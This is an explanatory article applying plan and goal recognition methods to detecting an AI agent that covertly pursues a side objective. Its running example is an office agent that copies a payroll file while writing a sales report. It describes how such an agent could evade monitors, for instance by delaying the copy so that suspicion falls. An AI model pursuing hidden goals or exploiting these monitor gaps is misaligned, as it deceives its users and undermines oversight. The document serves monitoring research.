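# Detecting a hidden side objective interleaved with an AI agent's assigned work

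## What is a hidden side objective, and what can an observer see of it?

A hidden side objective is a goal that an AI agent pursues alongside its assigned task, without the knowledge of the person who assigned it. For example, an office agent might do a good job compiling the sales report its user asked for, while using a few of its steps to copy the payroll file to an unauthorized location. Someone who reads the record afterwards sees a single list of actions, with no labels showing which goal each one served. Detection means identifying the actions that served the hidden goal, preferably before the file is copied.

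Researchers in AI planning have studied a close relative of this problem since the 1970s, mostly with human agents such as cooks, students crossing a campus and hackers inside a network. Goal recognition is the task of working out which goal an agent is pursuing, and plan recognition also covers how its actions fit together. According to the conference tutorial *Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition (PAIR)* (Mirsky, Keren and Geib, 2026), a goal recogniser returns a label, perhaps with a probability, while a plan recogniser returns a structure that includes the tasks the agent has finished and the ones still to come. Plan recognition is more useful for a mixed record, because an investigator wants to know which two or three steps were about the payroll file.

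### Agents and traces

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model reads a task and a description of the tools, then writes a command, such as a request to open a file. Ordinary software runs the command and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The loop repeats until the model signals that the task is finished. The agent's assigned task is the job it was openly given.

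The trace is the ordered record of this work, or whatever part of it an observer has. It contains the tool calls, their arguments and their outputs. *Recognizing the Goals of Uninspectable Agents* (2020) describes the leading goal recognisers as typically needing a sequence of actions paired with states, including parameters, and counts this among their strong assumptions. Such detail is hard to get when watching a person or a robot, but a software agent's logs come close to it. The logs still have gaps. Freedman and Zilberstein, in *A Unifying Perspective of Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition*, list the usual causes of gaps in observation: the observer "blinks", the sensors miss some kinds of action, or a transcript gives only the key moments. In software, a similar gap occurs when a single call runs a script and the log records the call but not the many operations inside it.

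Many traces also contain the model's written reasoning, its chain of thought, whereas classical goal recognition normally observes only actions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends checking this reasoning for signs of an intent to misbehave, but warns that the method misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity to use it may be fragile. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that, in practical settings, monitors with access to the reasoning outperform monitors given only actions. A classical recogniser applied to an agent would be one of these weaker, action-only monitors.

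A monitor here is any person or system, often another AI model, that reads a trace and scores how suspicious it is. According to METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use such monitors during training, evaluation and deployment.

Interleaving means mixing the steps of two or more plans in one sequence of actions. People often do this. *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* (Kautz, 1991) gives the example of a person who cashes a check on the way to a hunting trip. The simplest kind is an interruption, in which the agent pauses one plan, does part of another and returns to the first. Steps that serve both goals are harder to handle, because they can't be correctly assigned to just one.

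### Plans and what they cost

Planning research models the world as a set of states. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) uses a common formulation in which a state is a list of the facts that hold at some moment, such as that the agent has logged in or that the report does not exist yet. An action has preconditions (facts that must hold before the agent can take it), effects (facts it makes true or false) and a cost. A goal is a set of facts that should hold at the end. A plan for a goal is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state where the goal holds, with each action's preconditions met when the agent takes it.

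The cost of a plan π = a₁, …, aₙ is the sum of the costs of its actions, c(π) = c(a₁) + … + c(aₙ). If every action costs 1, a plan's cost is its length. A goal may have several lowest-cost plans, often with the same steps in a different order. These plans matter for recognition because a perfectly rational agent with that goal would follow one of them.

The office agent makes this concrete. Suppose every step costs 1. The cheapest plan for the sales report takes 10 steps. Copying the payroll file to a shared folder would take 5 steps on its own, but 3 of those are steps that the report needs anyway. An agent that does both therefore needs 10 + 5 − 3 = 12 steps. This is one way of mixing them:

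| Step | Action | Needed for the report | Needed for the payroll copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Log in to the file server | yes | yes |
| 2 | Open the finance directory | yes | yes |
| 3 | Connect to the shared folder | yes | yes |
| 4 | Read the January sales file | yes | |
| 5 | Read the payroll file | | yes |
| 6 | Read the February sales file | yes | |
| 7 | Read the March sales file | yes | |
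| 8 | Merge the three sales files | yes | |
| 9 | Compute the totals | yes | |
| 10 | Write the report | yes | |
| 11 | Write a copy of the payroll file to the shared folder | | yes |
| 12 | Save the report to the shared folder | yes | |

The side objective adds only two actions to an honest run, and neither looks odd next to the actions around it. The agent reads one extra file in the finance directory while it is reading sales files there, and it saves something extra to the shared folder just before a save it would have made anyway.

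### The goal recognition problem

Goal recognition infers an agent's goal from its actions. Ramírez and Geffner call it planning in reverse, because a planner starts with a goal and looks for actions that achieve it. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) gives the problem in its current standard form, as four parts ⟨Ξ, I, 𝒢, O⟩. Ξ is the planning domain (the possible states and actions), and I is the initial state. 𝒢 = {G₁, …, Gₙ} is the hypothesis set, the finite set of goals that the recogniser considers. O = ⟨a₁, …, aₖ⟩ is the sequence of observed actions. The recogniser has to rank the goals in 𝒢, or give each a probability, so that the true goal G* ranks highest.

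The observations can leave out some of the agent's actions, but the rest must be in order. If an agent performs a, b, c, d, e, a, then the observation sequence b, d, a fits what it did, but b, d, c does not, because c came before d. Ramírez and Geffner give the example of an agent that starts in room A of a building and is heading for room C, I or K. The observer sees it move from A to B and later from F to G. Some shortest route to I contains both moves, and so does some shortest route to K, but no shortest route to C does, so the observer rules out only C. Later methods use plan costs to estimate how likely each remaining goal is, instead of only ruling goals out.

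This doesn't require a view on what goes on inside the agent. Saying that an agent pursues a goal means that its actions belong to a plan that ends with certain facts being true. Mirsky and colleagues advise against using the phrase "intent recognition" because civilians, soldiers and two groups of philosophers all mean different things by it.

The definition refers to one true goal, and Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026) state explicitly in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* that the set contains a single correct hypothesis. This assumption comes partly from planning, where a problem has one goal, which the recognition problem replaces with a list of candidates. Treating the candidates as mutually exclusive also makes their probabilities add up to 1 and makes testing easy. For their 2010 benchmarks in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition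 Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, Ramírez and Geffner picked a hidden goal, generated a plan for it, showed the recogniser between 10% and 100% of the actions, and checked whether that goal was among the ones rated most likely.

There is also an older argument from simplicity. Kautz considers someone who gets a gun and then goes to a bank. The gun could be for a hunting trip and the bank visit could be about a check, but a plan to rob the bank explains both observations, so Kautz's theory selects it unless something rules it out. Preferring the explanation with the fewest goals seems right in general, but it misleads when an agent has a side objective, because most of the office trace can be explained by the single goal of writing a sales report.

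*Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (2019) allows for observed actions that are not part of any plan for the goal, and treats them as noise. This is sensible when the unexplained actions come from a failing sensor. In the office trace, though, a recogniser built to tolerate noise could ignore the two leftover steps, 5 and 11, and confidently conclude that the agent was compiling a sales report. That conclusion would be correct but incomplete, because it would leave those two steps unexplained.

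The assumption is less restrictive than it looks, however, because a goal is a set of facts. "The report exists and the payroll file is in the shared folder" is therefore also a goal, and the hypothesis set can include it as a single entry. Ramírez and Geffner did this in a network-intrusion test, where the candidates included combinations of up to three attacks on three servers. The formal definition can therefore cover a side objective if someone has included the combination in the hypothesis set. *Agent-Centered Plan and Goal Recognition*, a research proposal by Kaminka, says that planner-based methods still have difficulty recognising combinations of known goals and goals that the observer has never heard of. The tutorial by Mirsky and colleagues still lists agents with more than one goal as an open challenge.

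### Whether the agent cares about being watched

Recognition problems also differ in how the agent behaves towards the observer. In keyhole recognition, the agent is unaware of the observer or indifferent to it. In intended recognition, the agent helps the observer by arranging its actions so that their purpose is clear. (Kautz credits both terms to Cohen, Perrault and Allen in 1981.) Robots that work next to people are a natural example of intended recognition. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström propose a way for a planner to choose the plan that best distinguishes its goal from the alternatives for an observer. In adversarial recognition, the agent hinders the observer.

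Researchers do not use the term "adversarial" entirely consistently. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka, in *Keyhole Adversarial Plan Recognition for Recognition of Suspicious and Anomalous Behavior*, call an agent adversarial if its goals oppose the observer's, even if it does not try to hide them. A thief who doesn't know he is on camera is therefore an adversary in a keyhole setting, because he has a bad goal whether or not he conceals it.

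Early work on hostile agents treated concealment mainly as a problem of missing data. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents*, Geib and Goldman (2001) dropped the assumption that the observer sees every action, and their recogniser inferred the steps that must have happened unseen. Lisý, Píbil and colleagues objected in *Game-theoretic Approach to Adversarial Plan Recognition* that such models treat the gaps as accidental, when a hostile agent chooses its actions with the observer in mind. They modelled the problem as a game in which the agent's payoff from a plan falls with each step the observer correctly identifies.

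In an example from Lisý and colleagues, the plan an observer infers depends on what the observer assumes about the agent. The agent has three plans, A, B and C, worth 9, 9 and 7 to it, and the observations alone give them probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. An ordinary recogniser picks C. So does one that multiplies probability by value, since the products are 1.8, 2.7 and 3.5. But a fully rational agent would never choose C when A and B are worth more, so Lisý and colleagues pick B, the more probable of the two. Their answer depends on the agent being fully rational, which is a strong assumption to make about any agent.

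A side objective is one that the people who assigned the task do not know about. Detecting it is a keyhole recognition problem if the agent makes no effort to hide it, and an adversarial one if the agent picks its steps to look innocent. In the adversarial case, which is the worrying one, the same trace may show the agent openly explaining each step of its work on the report while being evasive about the payroll file. Lisý and colleagues noted in 2012 that most plan recognition research assumes an indifferent or helpful agent. Its accuracy figures therefore probably overstate how well its methods would work in the adversarial case.

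### From recognisers to monitors

Planning research is linked to agent monitoring mostly by analogy. No published work appears to have run a plan-recognition algorithm on the traces of language-model agents with covert side tasks. Parts of the analogy look sound, such as the detailed logs, but others need testing. Classical recognisers rely on a complete model of the available actions, while an agent with a command line can type almost anything. These recognisers also assume fairly efficient behaviour, and Ramírez and Geffner's first method would rule out the true goal if the agent took one visibly wasteful step. Language-model agents retry, backtrack and open files they turn out not to need, so an extra step is weaker evidence of an extra goal than it would be in a planning benchmark.

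Goal recognition and agent monitoring are also evaluated differently. In a standard recognition benchmark, the true goal is always on the list of candidates, and the recogniser only has to find it. Freedman and Zilberstein point out that it is much harder to define the case where none of the hypotheses is right. Most of the runs a monitor checks are honest and contain no side objective, and three measures describe how well it performs under these conditions.

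The true-positive rate is the share of bad runs that the monitor flags. If 100 runs contain a side objective and the monitor flags 80 of them, the rate is 80%. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka call this measure recall.

The false-positive rate is the share of honest runs that the monitor flags, so 20 flagged runs out of 1,000 honest ones is a rate of 2%. Some evaluations count honest steps instead of honest runs, which gives a different number for the same monitor. Lowering the score at which a monitor raises an alarm can raise either rate but cannot reduce it.

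AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so it doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If two bad runs score 9 and 4 and two honest runs score 5 and 1, the bad run scores higher in three of the four pairs of one bad and one honest run, so the AUROC is 0.75.

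## How can a library of known plans be used to separate interleaved goals?

A plan library is a list of known goals with one or more recipes for achieving each. A library for the office agent would contain the ten steps of the sales report and, if its author had thought to include them, the five steps of copying the payroll file. A recogniser uses the library to find which recipes, interleaved in what order, could have produced the trace, so it doesn't have to work out how each goal could be achieved.

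### Explaining a trace with the fewest plans

Henry Kautz and James Allen gave this problem its classic form in a 1986 paper, which Mirsky and colleagues present in the historical part of their tutorial. Kautz and Allen represented the library as a graph, with top-level activities, such as preparing a meal, above the actions that make them up. A set of top-level activities explains a trace if every observed action is part of at least one activity in the set. Kautz and Allen preferred the smallest such set.

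*A New Model of Plan Recognition* (Goldman, Geib and Miller, 1999) illustrates the rule with an imaginary space station. Opening access panel 1 and starting generator B are steps in both a plan for producing more power and a plan for producing more oxygen. An observer who sees both actions needs only one plan to explain them, but can't tell which. If the operator then checks the temperature, no single plan includes all three actions, so the explanation has to include a second goal, raising the temperature.

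The same thing happens in the office trace. One plan covers steps 1 to 4, but reading the payroll file at step 5 is not part of the report, so the smallest explanation now needs two plans. A preference for few goals therefore still allows a side objective to be found, but only once an action appears that the assigned task can't explain. The side objective may never be found if a larger innocent plan covers everything. Suppose the library also contains an annual audit, which involves reading the sales and payroll files, writing a report and saving copies of them all to the shared folder. One audit then explains all twelve steps, so under Kautz and Allen's rule it is chosen over a report plus a payroll copy, even if the company holds an audit only once a decade.

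Probabilities fix part of this problem. Eugene Charniak and Robert Goldman argued in 1993 for treating plan recognition as Bayesian inference, which gives each explanation a prior probability. When goals are equally likely, this still favours explanations with fewer goals, because each extra goal multiplies the prior by another number below 1. But suppose half of all runs involve a sales report, one in 100 involves copying the payroll file and one in 10,000 is an audit. If the agent adopts goals independently, the report and the copy together have a prior of 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, which is 50 times the audit's 0.0001, so the explanation with two goals is strongly favoured.

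### The pending-set model

Goldman and colleagues wanted software that could help people follow crisis procedures in industrial plants, where operators do several things at once. Their model describes how an agent carries out plans, and recognition consists of running it backwards. The agent behaves as follows:

1. At the start, it adopts a set of goals. Each has a prior probability, which can depend on the circumstances.
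2. It chooses one recipe from the library for each goal.
3. The recipes determine its pending set, meaning all the actions it could do next because it has finished whatever must come before them.
4. It picks one pending action and does it. That action leaves the pending set, and any action that it has made possible enters. The agent then picks again.

This model needs no special treatment for interleaving, because the pending set holds the next steps of all the agent's plans at once. An action can also belong to more than one plan, which Goldman and colleagues say many earlier systems did not allow.

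An explanation e of a trace O specifies the goals, the recipes and the plan or plans that each action belongs to. Geib, Maraist and Goldman (2008), in *A New Probabilistic Plan Recognition Algorithm Based on String Rewriting*, calculate its probability as a product of three parts. In slightly simplified notation:

P(e, O) = ∏ P(Gᵢ) × ∏ P(mⱼ) × ∏ 1/|Sₖ|

Here the Gᵢ are the goals in the explanation, the mⱼ are the choices of recipe, and Sₖ is the pending set just before the k-th action. The last part has this form because the model treats all pending actions as equally likely. To get the probability of a goal, the recogniser adds the probabilities of the explanations that include it and divides by the total for all explanations. The probabilities of different goals can add up to more than 1 because an agent can have several goals at once. For example, when the space station operator opens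 panel 1 and then checks the temperature, Goldman and colleagues calculate a probability of 1 for raising the temperature and 0.66 each for power and oxygen.

A smaller example of theirs shows how a goal can become less probable when the trace doesn't require it. Plans p and q both start with action a, after which p continues with b and q with d. Each plan has a prior of 1/2. Once the agent does a, it must have p, q or both, and these three cases are equally likely, so p and q each have a probability of 2/3. If the agent then does b, it can't have q alone. An agent with only p had to do b, but an agent with both plans could equally have done d, so p alone is now twice as likely as both. The probability of q therefore falls to 1/3, below its prior. The method still favors explanations with few goals, as Kautz and Allen's does, but less strongly.

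The model also distinguishes the agent's actions from those of others. If an assistant program does b on the agent's behalf, the probability of p stays at 2/3, because the action is not evidence of what the agent wants. This distinction would also matter for AI agents, because the software around an agent may load files or start jobs automatically, and a recogniser should not count those steps as evidence about the agent's goals.

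### The office trace, step by step

In this invented example, half of all runs include a sales report, 1% include copying the payroll file, and 4% include opening the payroll file just to look at it. Goldman and colleagues allow for such aimless looks because plant operators often glance at a reading when they have nothing else to do. The report has two equally likely recipes: merging the three monthly sales files or exporting the figures from a dashboard. Every plan begins with the same three set-up steps in the same order, but the agent can read the sales files in any order.

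The set-up steps are the actions that serve both goals. If the agent has both goals, a single log-in counts towards both recipes. During these steps the pending set contains just one action under every explanation, so each step contributes a factor of 1 and provides no evidence about the payroll file.

At step 4 the agent reads the January sales file. An agent that is only compiling the report has three files to choose from at this point, while one that also wants the payroll file has four. The probabilities are:

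- report only: 0.5 × 0.5 × 1/3 ≈ 0.0833
- report and a look at the payroll file: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.04 × 1/4 = 0.0025
- report and payroll copy: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 1/4 = 0.000625

Dividing by the total gives the payroll copy a probability of 0.7%. A recogniser that adds the payroll goal only at step 5 has to correct the probability of step 4 from 1/3 to 1/4, because the agent could have read the payroll file then and didn't. Geib and colleagues build this correction into their algorithm.

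Step 5, reading the payroll file, rules out the report-only explanation. The two remaining explanations make this step equally likely, so their relative probabilities depend only on their priors, and the probability that the agent plans to copy the file rises to 20%. After this step the two explanations predict different behavior, because an agent that plans to copy the file has one more action left to take than an agent that only wanted to read it.

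| Latest step | Report only | Report and a look | Report and payroll copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Read the January sales file | 96.4% | 2.9% | 0.7% |
| 5. Read the payroll file | 0 | 80% | 20% |
| 6. Read the February sales file | 0 | 85.7% | 14.3% |
| 7. Read the March sales file | 0 | 92.3% | 7.7% |
| 8. Merge the three sales files | 0 | 96% | 4% |
| 9. Compute the totals | 0 | 98% | 2% |
| 10. Write the report | 0 | 99% | 1% |
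| 11. Write a copy of the payroll file | 0 | 0 | 100% |

(The table leaves out the possibility that the agent wants both a look and a copy, which would change the figures only slightly.)

The recogniser separates the goals correctly in the end, but the probability it assigns to the hidden objective is close to its lowest just before the file is gone. That probability falls from 20% to 1% because the agent keeps not doing something it supposedly wants to do, which Goldman and colleagues call negative evidence. They present the use of such evidence as an advantage over earlier systems, and it is one for a plant operator. In their example, power and oxygen both start at 0.64. After two more actions with no sign of the oxygen generator, power has risen to 0.83 and oxygen has dropped to 0.31.

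An agent that hides its side objective can exploit this by waiting. Goldman and colleagues mention a possible refinement in which an action becomes more likely the longer it has been pending, but this would make suspicion fall even faster while the agent waits. A monitor built on the model would probably need either to assume that a concealing agent loses nothing by waiting or to raise alarms based on the highest probability a goal has reached so far, which here is 20% at step 5.

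### How the number of explanations grows

Two plans can be interleaved in many ways. If the ten report steps have a fixed order, and so do the two extra payroll steps, the payroll steps can occupy any 2 of the 12 places. That gives 12!/(10! × 2!) = 66 possible orders, or 36 if both payroll steps must come after the set-up steps. This is a problem for methods that parse a plan as if it were a sentence, using a conventional grammar, because the grammar needs separate rules for different orders.

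A trace records the order of an agent's steps, but a recogniser still has to infer which goal each step served. If each of 12 steps serves one of two goals, there are 2¹² = 4,096 possible labellings, or 3¹² = 531,441 if a step can also serve both.

The library eliminates most of these labellings immediately. In the office example, only one is left for an agent with both goals, because every step after the set-up belongs to just one of the recipes. The library eliminates far fewer when the actions fit many goals. In *Using Lexicalized Grammars and Headedness for Approximate Plan Recognition*, Geib gives the example of an attacker who scans a computer network. Almost every kind of attack starts with a scan, so the recogniser has to keep explanations for data theft, denial of service and many other goals, plus their combinations. Geib showed in 2004 that the number of explanations can grow exponentially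 for libraries with this kind of structure. AI agents may well be a hard case, since listing a directory or reading a file is a step towards nearly any goal.

Yappr, the algorithm by Geib and colleagues, needs less computation for each explanation. An earlier recogniser called PHATT stored explanations as partial trees and copied whole trees whenever a new action could fit in more than one place. Yappr stores only the outstanding steps of each plan and their required order. For each new action, it tries crossing off an outstanding step, expanding an outstanding subtask that could begin with this action, and starting a new plan. Each option that works produces a new explanation. If none works, Yappr discards the existing explanation.

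Geib and colleagues timed both programs on libraries of 100 goals, with 100 traces of nine actions for each type of ordering. The mean times in milliseconds were:

| Order of the steps within a recipe | PHATT | Yappr |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 40.7 | 7.4 |
| One step must come first | 19.3 | 6.6 |
| One step must come last | 192.7 | 20.3 |
| Any order | did not finish | 15,728 |

When steps could come in any order, PHATT failed to finish even when given several minutes. These tests were also easier than the office problem in that every trace came from a single goal and contained no noise. Yappr does not reduce the number of explanations, which can still be exponential. It took almost 16 seconds to process nine unordered actions on a computer from the 2000s. Even on a modern computer, a trace of several hundred loosely ordered actions would probably take too long without further shortcuts.

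The saving also came with the restriction that Yappr's procedure attaches each observed action to one plan, so it can't directly count a single log-in towards both the report and the payroll copy. Someone writing a library for the office agent could avoid this problem by leaving the set-up steps out of the payroll recipe. That would work for log-ins, but less well when the shared steps are what make the side objective recognisable.

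Geib's other approach, a recogniser called ELEXIR, reduces the number of explanations by delaying commitment to a plan. Whoever writes the library chooses one action in each plan as its "head", and ELEXIR doesn't consider the plan until that action occurs. In Geib's example, Leslie picks up a bag, picks up a gun and enters a bank. The head of the robbery plan is threatening the teller, so until then ELEXIR's only explanation is that Leslie wanted to do three unrelated things. Geib acknowledges that this clashes with intuition. For the office agent, the choice of head would determine how early a warning could come. If the head is writing the payroll copy, ELEXIR can't detect the plan until the damage is done. Choosing reading the payroll file as the head would let ELEXIR consider the plan from step 5, but it would then also have to consider the plan in every honest run that opens the file.

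To compensate, Geib adds a way to test for a particular goal before its head has appeared. ELEXIR inserts the goal into an explanation, removes all the actions that no longer need a separate reason, and measures how much more probable the explanation becomes. The robbery does well on this test because one unlikely goal replaces three unrelated ones. An overseer could use the same test to measure how much better a payroll theft would explain an agent's actions so far. However, ELEXIR has had little testing. Geib ran it on small hand-made problems, described the evidence on its performance as anecdotal, and gave no run times.

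### Learning the plans from data

An alternative to writing a plan library by hand is to record people pursuing known goals and learn which actions tend to follow one another. Chai and Yang (2005), in *Multiple-Goal Recognition from Low-Level Signals*, did this for a professor carrying a wireless device around an office area. The device measured the signal strength of three access points about once a second. One part of the system turned these readings into actions such as "walk in hallway 4" or "print", and another inferred goals from the actions. There were eight goals, including attending a seminar in a particular room and leaving by a particular entrance, plus a default goal for everything else.

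Chai and Yang's main criticism of earlier recognisers is that the goals compete to explain the whole trace. If two goals each end up with a probability of one half, this could mean that the recogniser can't tell which one the person has, or that the person has both. Chai and Yang instead give each goal its own small model, which can be running, suspended or finished. Each model contains the learned probability Tₖ(a, b) that a person with goal k does action b after action a, and the default model contains the corresponding T₀. When a new action aₜ arrives, the model for goal k compares two numbers. It suspends itself if

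Tₖ(last action it accepted, aₜ) < T₀(aₜ₋₁, aₜ),

that is, if aimless behaviour explains the new action better than progress towards the goal does. A suspended model remembers the last action it accepted and can resume from there. Because the models don't compete, two of them can accept the same action, so shared steps cause no difficulty.

In one of Chai and Yang's examples, a professor walks from the office to a printer, turns back and leaves by entrance 2. A recogniser that assumes a single goal attributes the entire walk to the default goal and misses both the printing and the exit. Chai and Yang's recogniser suspends the exit goal during the detour to the printer, resumes it afterwards and identifies both goals.

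They tested it on 850 traces with one goal and 1,050 with two or three. They compared it with a recogniser built for single goals and with a method from robot football that can recognise several goals but can't treat any of them as suspended.

| Recogniser | Accuracy on single-goal traces | Accuracy on multiple-goal traces |
|---|---|---|
| Single goal | 97.8% | 24.5% |
| Several goals, no suspension | 95.5% | 79.1% |
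| Chai and Yang | 94.6% | 91.4% |

This is good evidence that a recogniser needs to allow for several goals explicitly. The accuracy figures for multiple goals may be somewhat inflated, though, because Chai and Yang made those traces by splicing together pieces of the single-goal ones. A person who really has two errands might take a different route from either of the original walks. The error rate on single-goal traces also rises from 2.2% to 5.4%, which matters for monitoring because most of the runs a monitor checks would have a single goal. Chai and Yang don't break these errors down, so it isn't clear how often the recogniser inferred a second goal that the professor didn't have.

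Chai and Yang assume that a person who ignores a goal for long enough has given it up, so they delete a suspended model after it has skipped a set number of actions. That rule would need changing for an agent that is hiding a goal. The office agent does five report steps between reading the payroll file and copying it, so with a limit of four, the recogniser would have dropped the payroll goal before the copy.

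Hu and Yang (2008), in *CIGAR*, object that existing methods for multiple goals either reduce the problem to a single goal or ignore uncertainty. Their system handles interleaved and simultaneous goals separately. For interleaved goals, it uses a skip-chain conditional random field, a statistical model that labels the items in a sequence and can link items that are far apart. Such a link could connect step 5 of the office trace to step 11 despite the report steps in between. For simultaneous goals, CIGAR adjusts each goal's probability using a graph of correlations between goals. Hu and Yang report improved accuracy on several real-world datasets from wireless and sensor networks, and say that splitting the problem in two avoids the heavy training a combined model would need.

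The correlation graph may be a weakness when the second goal is covert. If the training data consists of ordinary work, payroll theft will hardly ever appear in it alongside sales reports, so the system has little basis for estimating how the two correlate. Learned recognisers generally need examples of the goals they must find, and a company is unlikely to have many recordings of agents pursuing side objectives.

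### Objectives that aren't in the library

The main objection to all these methods is that a library can't contain an objective nobody thought of. Researchers recognised this early. Kautz explicitly limited his theory to observers with complete knowledge of the domain. *Assimilation in Plan Recognition via Truth Maintenance with Reduced Redundancy* (1990) says that most plan recognition research relies on a complete set of stored plans, and that such systems "simply fail" on a new one. This is an inconvenience in ordinary assistance software, but it is much more serious when detecting side objectives, because an overseer most needs help with the unexpected ones.

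The 1990 work's solution is to supply new planning information when the recogniser needs it and add it to the candidate explanations. That could work in a conversation with a cooperative user, but an agent with a covert objective is the one that knows the plan, and it has no reason to describe it honestly.

Chai and Yang's default goal offers some protection, since it covers any behaviour that the other goals don't explain. But they define it to include both random actions and purposeful actions towards goals outside the model. An agent stealing a file in an unfamiliar way would get the same label as one acting at random.

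Geib and colleagues add rules to the library that allow any action to be a goal in itself. If the library had no recipe for copying the payroll file, Yappr could still explain the office trace as a sales report plus two isolated actions, reading the payroll file and writing a copy of it. This explanation wouldn't connect the two actions or identify their purpose, but it would point an investigator to the right two steps out of twelve. Its probability is low because each isolated action contributes its own small prior. If even the best explanation is unusually improbable, that could itself be a warning.

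This approach has two limits. Honest agents also leave isolated actions behind, so the leftovers are worth investigating only if they are rare or look dangerous. The rules also cover only actions that the library lists. If an agent with a command line wrote a script that wasn't listed, Yappr could not extend any of its explanations and would discard them all. A practical system would therefore have to sort the agent's commands into a manageable set of action types before recognition begins, much as Chai and Yang turned signal strengths into movements. A language model could plausibly do the sorting, but assigning a script to the wrong type would cause errors in every later step.

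A library could also focus on the goals an overseer fears most, which would take fewer recipes, but someone would still have to imagine each one. In *A planning approach to the recognition of multiple goals*, Chen, Chen and colleagues consider the human effort of building a library a serious obstacle even for ordinary goals. They propose using a planner to recognise multiple goals instead, so the observer must supply the possible goals and actions but not the recipes.

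## How can a planner infer several goals without a library of plans?

A planner works from descriptions of the available actions instead of recipes. For the office agent, someone would have to specify what each action requires, such as an open directory for reading a file or a connection to the folder for saving one. The planner could then find the ten-step report plan, the five-step payroll plan, and the 12-step plan for doing both with a single log-in. Ramírez and Geffner consider these joint plans a major advantage over libraries, because it is often unclear from two separate recipes whether an agent could combine them.

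### Comparing the costs of plans

Ramírez and Geffner's first method, from 2009, keeps a goal only if at least one optimal plan for it contains all the observed actions in the right order. To check this with a planner, they turn the observations into extra goals. They add a copy of each observed action that also makes a new fact true, roughly "the third observation has happened". The planner can use the copy for the third observation only after the fact for the second is true. The method keeps the original goal if the planner can find a plan that achieves it and all the extra facts, and is still optimal for the original goal alone.

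In one example, the possible goals are to stack lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". The optimal plan for each word has a cost of 14. When the plan must also include the observed moves, only "tray" still has a plan with that cost, so the recogniser selects it.

Suppose the hypotheses for the office trace are the report, the payroll copy and both together. The plan cost for the report alone is 10, but it rises to 12 if the plan has to include everything the agent did. For the payroll copy, it rises from 5 to 12. For both together, it is 12 either way, so this is the only hypothesis left, and it is the right one. But the method would also rule out the report if an honest agent opened one wrong file.

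The 2010 version ranks goals instead of eliminating them. For each goal G and observation sequence O, it computes the difference

D = c(G with O) − c(G without O).

The first term is the cost of the cheapest plan for G that contains the observed actions in order, and the second is the cost of the cheapest plan for G that doesn't. Ramírez and Geffner assume that agents prefer cheap plans, with the probability of a plan proportional to e^(−b × cost) for some positive constant b. Comparing the best plan of each kind then gives

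P(O | G) / P(not O | G) = e^(−bD).

Since the two probabilities add up to 1, the likelihood of the observations is

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + e^(bD)).

A goal gets a likelihood of 0.5 if including the observed actions makes no difference to the cost of reaching it. The likelihood is lower if those actions raised the cost, and higher if avoiding them would have cost more.

Ramírez and Geffner illustrate this with an agent that crosses an 11 × 11 grid towards one of six goals by a slightly roundabout route. Its moves don't fit a shortest path to any goal, so the 2009 method would rule out all six. After six moves, the shortest path to goal A that includes those moves has a length of about 11.2, against 8.1 for the shortest path that doesn't, so D is about 3.2. For goal C, D is only about 0.8. With b = 1, the likelihoods are about 0.04 for A and 0.30 for C. Later moves shift the probability to E,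 the agent's actual goal.

The second term of D excludes plans that contain the observations because this helps distinguish between goals. For example, suppose an agent that can't move diagonally takes one step up. Its three possible goals are all above it, but only the middle one is directly above. The step up is on a shortest path to each goal, so comparing it with the shortest plan overall would not separate them. However, an agent heading for the middle goal had to start by going up, while one heading for the left or right goal could have moved sideways first. The step up is therefore more likely if the agent is heading for the middle goal, and D reflects that.

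### The office trace

For the full 12-step trace, the shortest report plan that includes every observed action takes 12 steps, and the shortest one that doesn't takes 10, so D = 2. An agent with both goals needs 12 steps whether it follows the observed order or another one, so D = 0. With b = 1, the likelihoods are 1/(1 + e²) ≈ 0.119 for the report alone and 0.5 for both goals, a ratio of about 4. With b = 3, the report-only likelihood falls to 0.0025 and the ratio rises to about 200.

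The same calculation works while the agent is still running:

| Latest step | D, report only | D, both goals | Likelihood ratio, b = 1 | Likelihood ratio, b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Read the January sales file | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5. Read the payroll file | 1 | 0 | 1.9 | 10.5 |
| 6 to 10. Work on the report | 1 | 0 | 1.9 | 10.5 |
| 11. Write a copy of the payroll file | 2 | 0 | 4.2 | 202 |
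| 12. Save the report | 2 | 0 | 4.2 | 202 |

The constant b describes how efficient the agent is assumed to be. Each extra step makes a plan e^b times less likely, which is a factor of 2.7 for b = 1 and 20 for b = 3. Two extra steps are therefore much stronger evidence when the agent rarely wastes steps than when it often does. Ramírez and Geffner don't derive b from data. For an AI agent, a monitor's designer would probably have to estimate it from honest runs of the same agent on similar tasks, and the retries and dead ends common in such runs would lower the estimate. Even a ratio of 200 may not justify an accusation, because the prior probability of a side objective is usually low.

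Wasted steps alone are not evidence of a second goal. Suppose an honest agent takes the ten report steps and opens two irrelevant files. For the report alone, D is again 12 − 10 = 2. For both goals, a plan that includes these 12 actions would still need the two payroll steps, so D = 14 − 12 = 2. The likelihoods are equal, so the detour provides no evidence of a payroll copy. The likelihood ratio grows only when the extra steps are required for the second goal. If there are k such steps, the ratio is (1 + e^(bk))/2, assuming that an agent with both goals could have used another order with the same number of steps.

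Unlike in the pending-set model, suspicion doesn't fall while the agent waits. The ratio stays the same from step 5 to step 10, so an agent gains nothing by delaying the copy.

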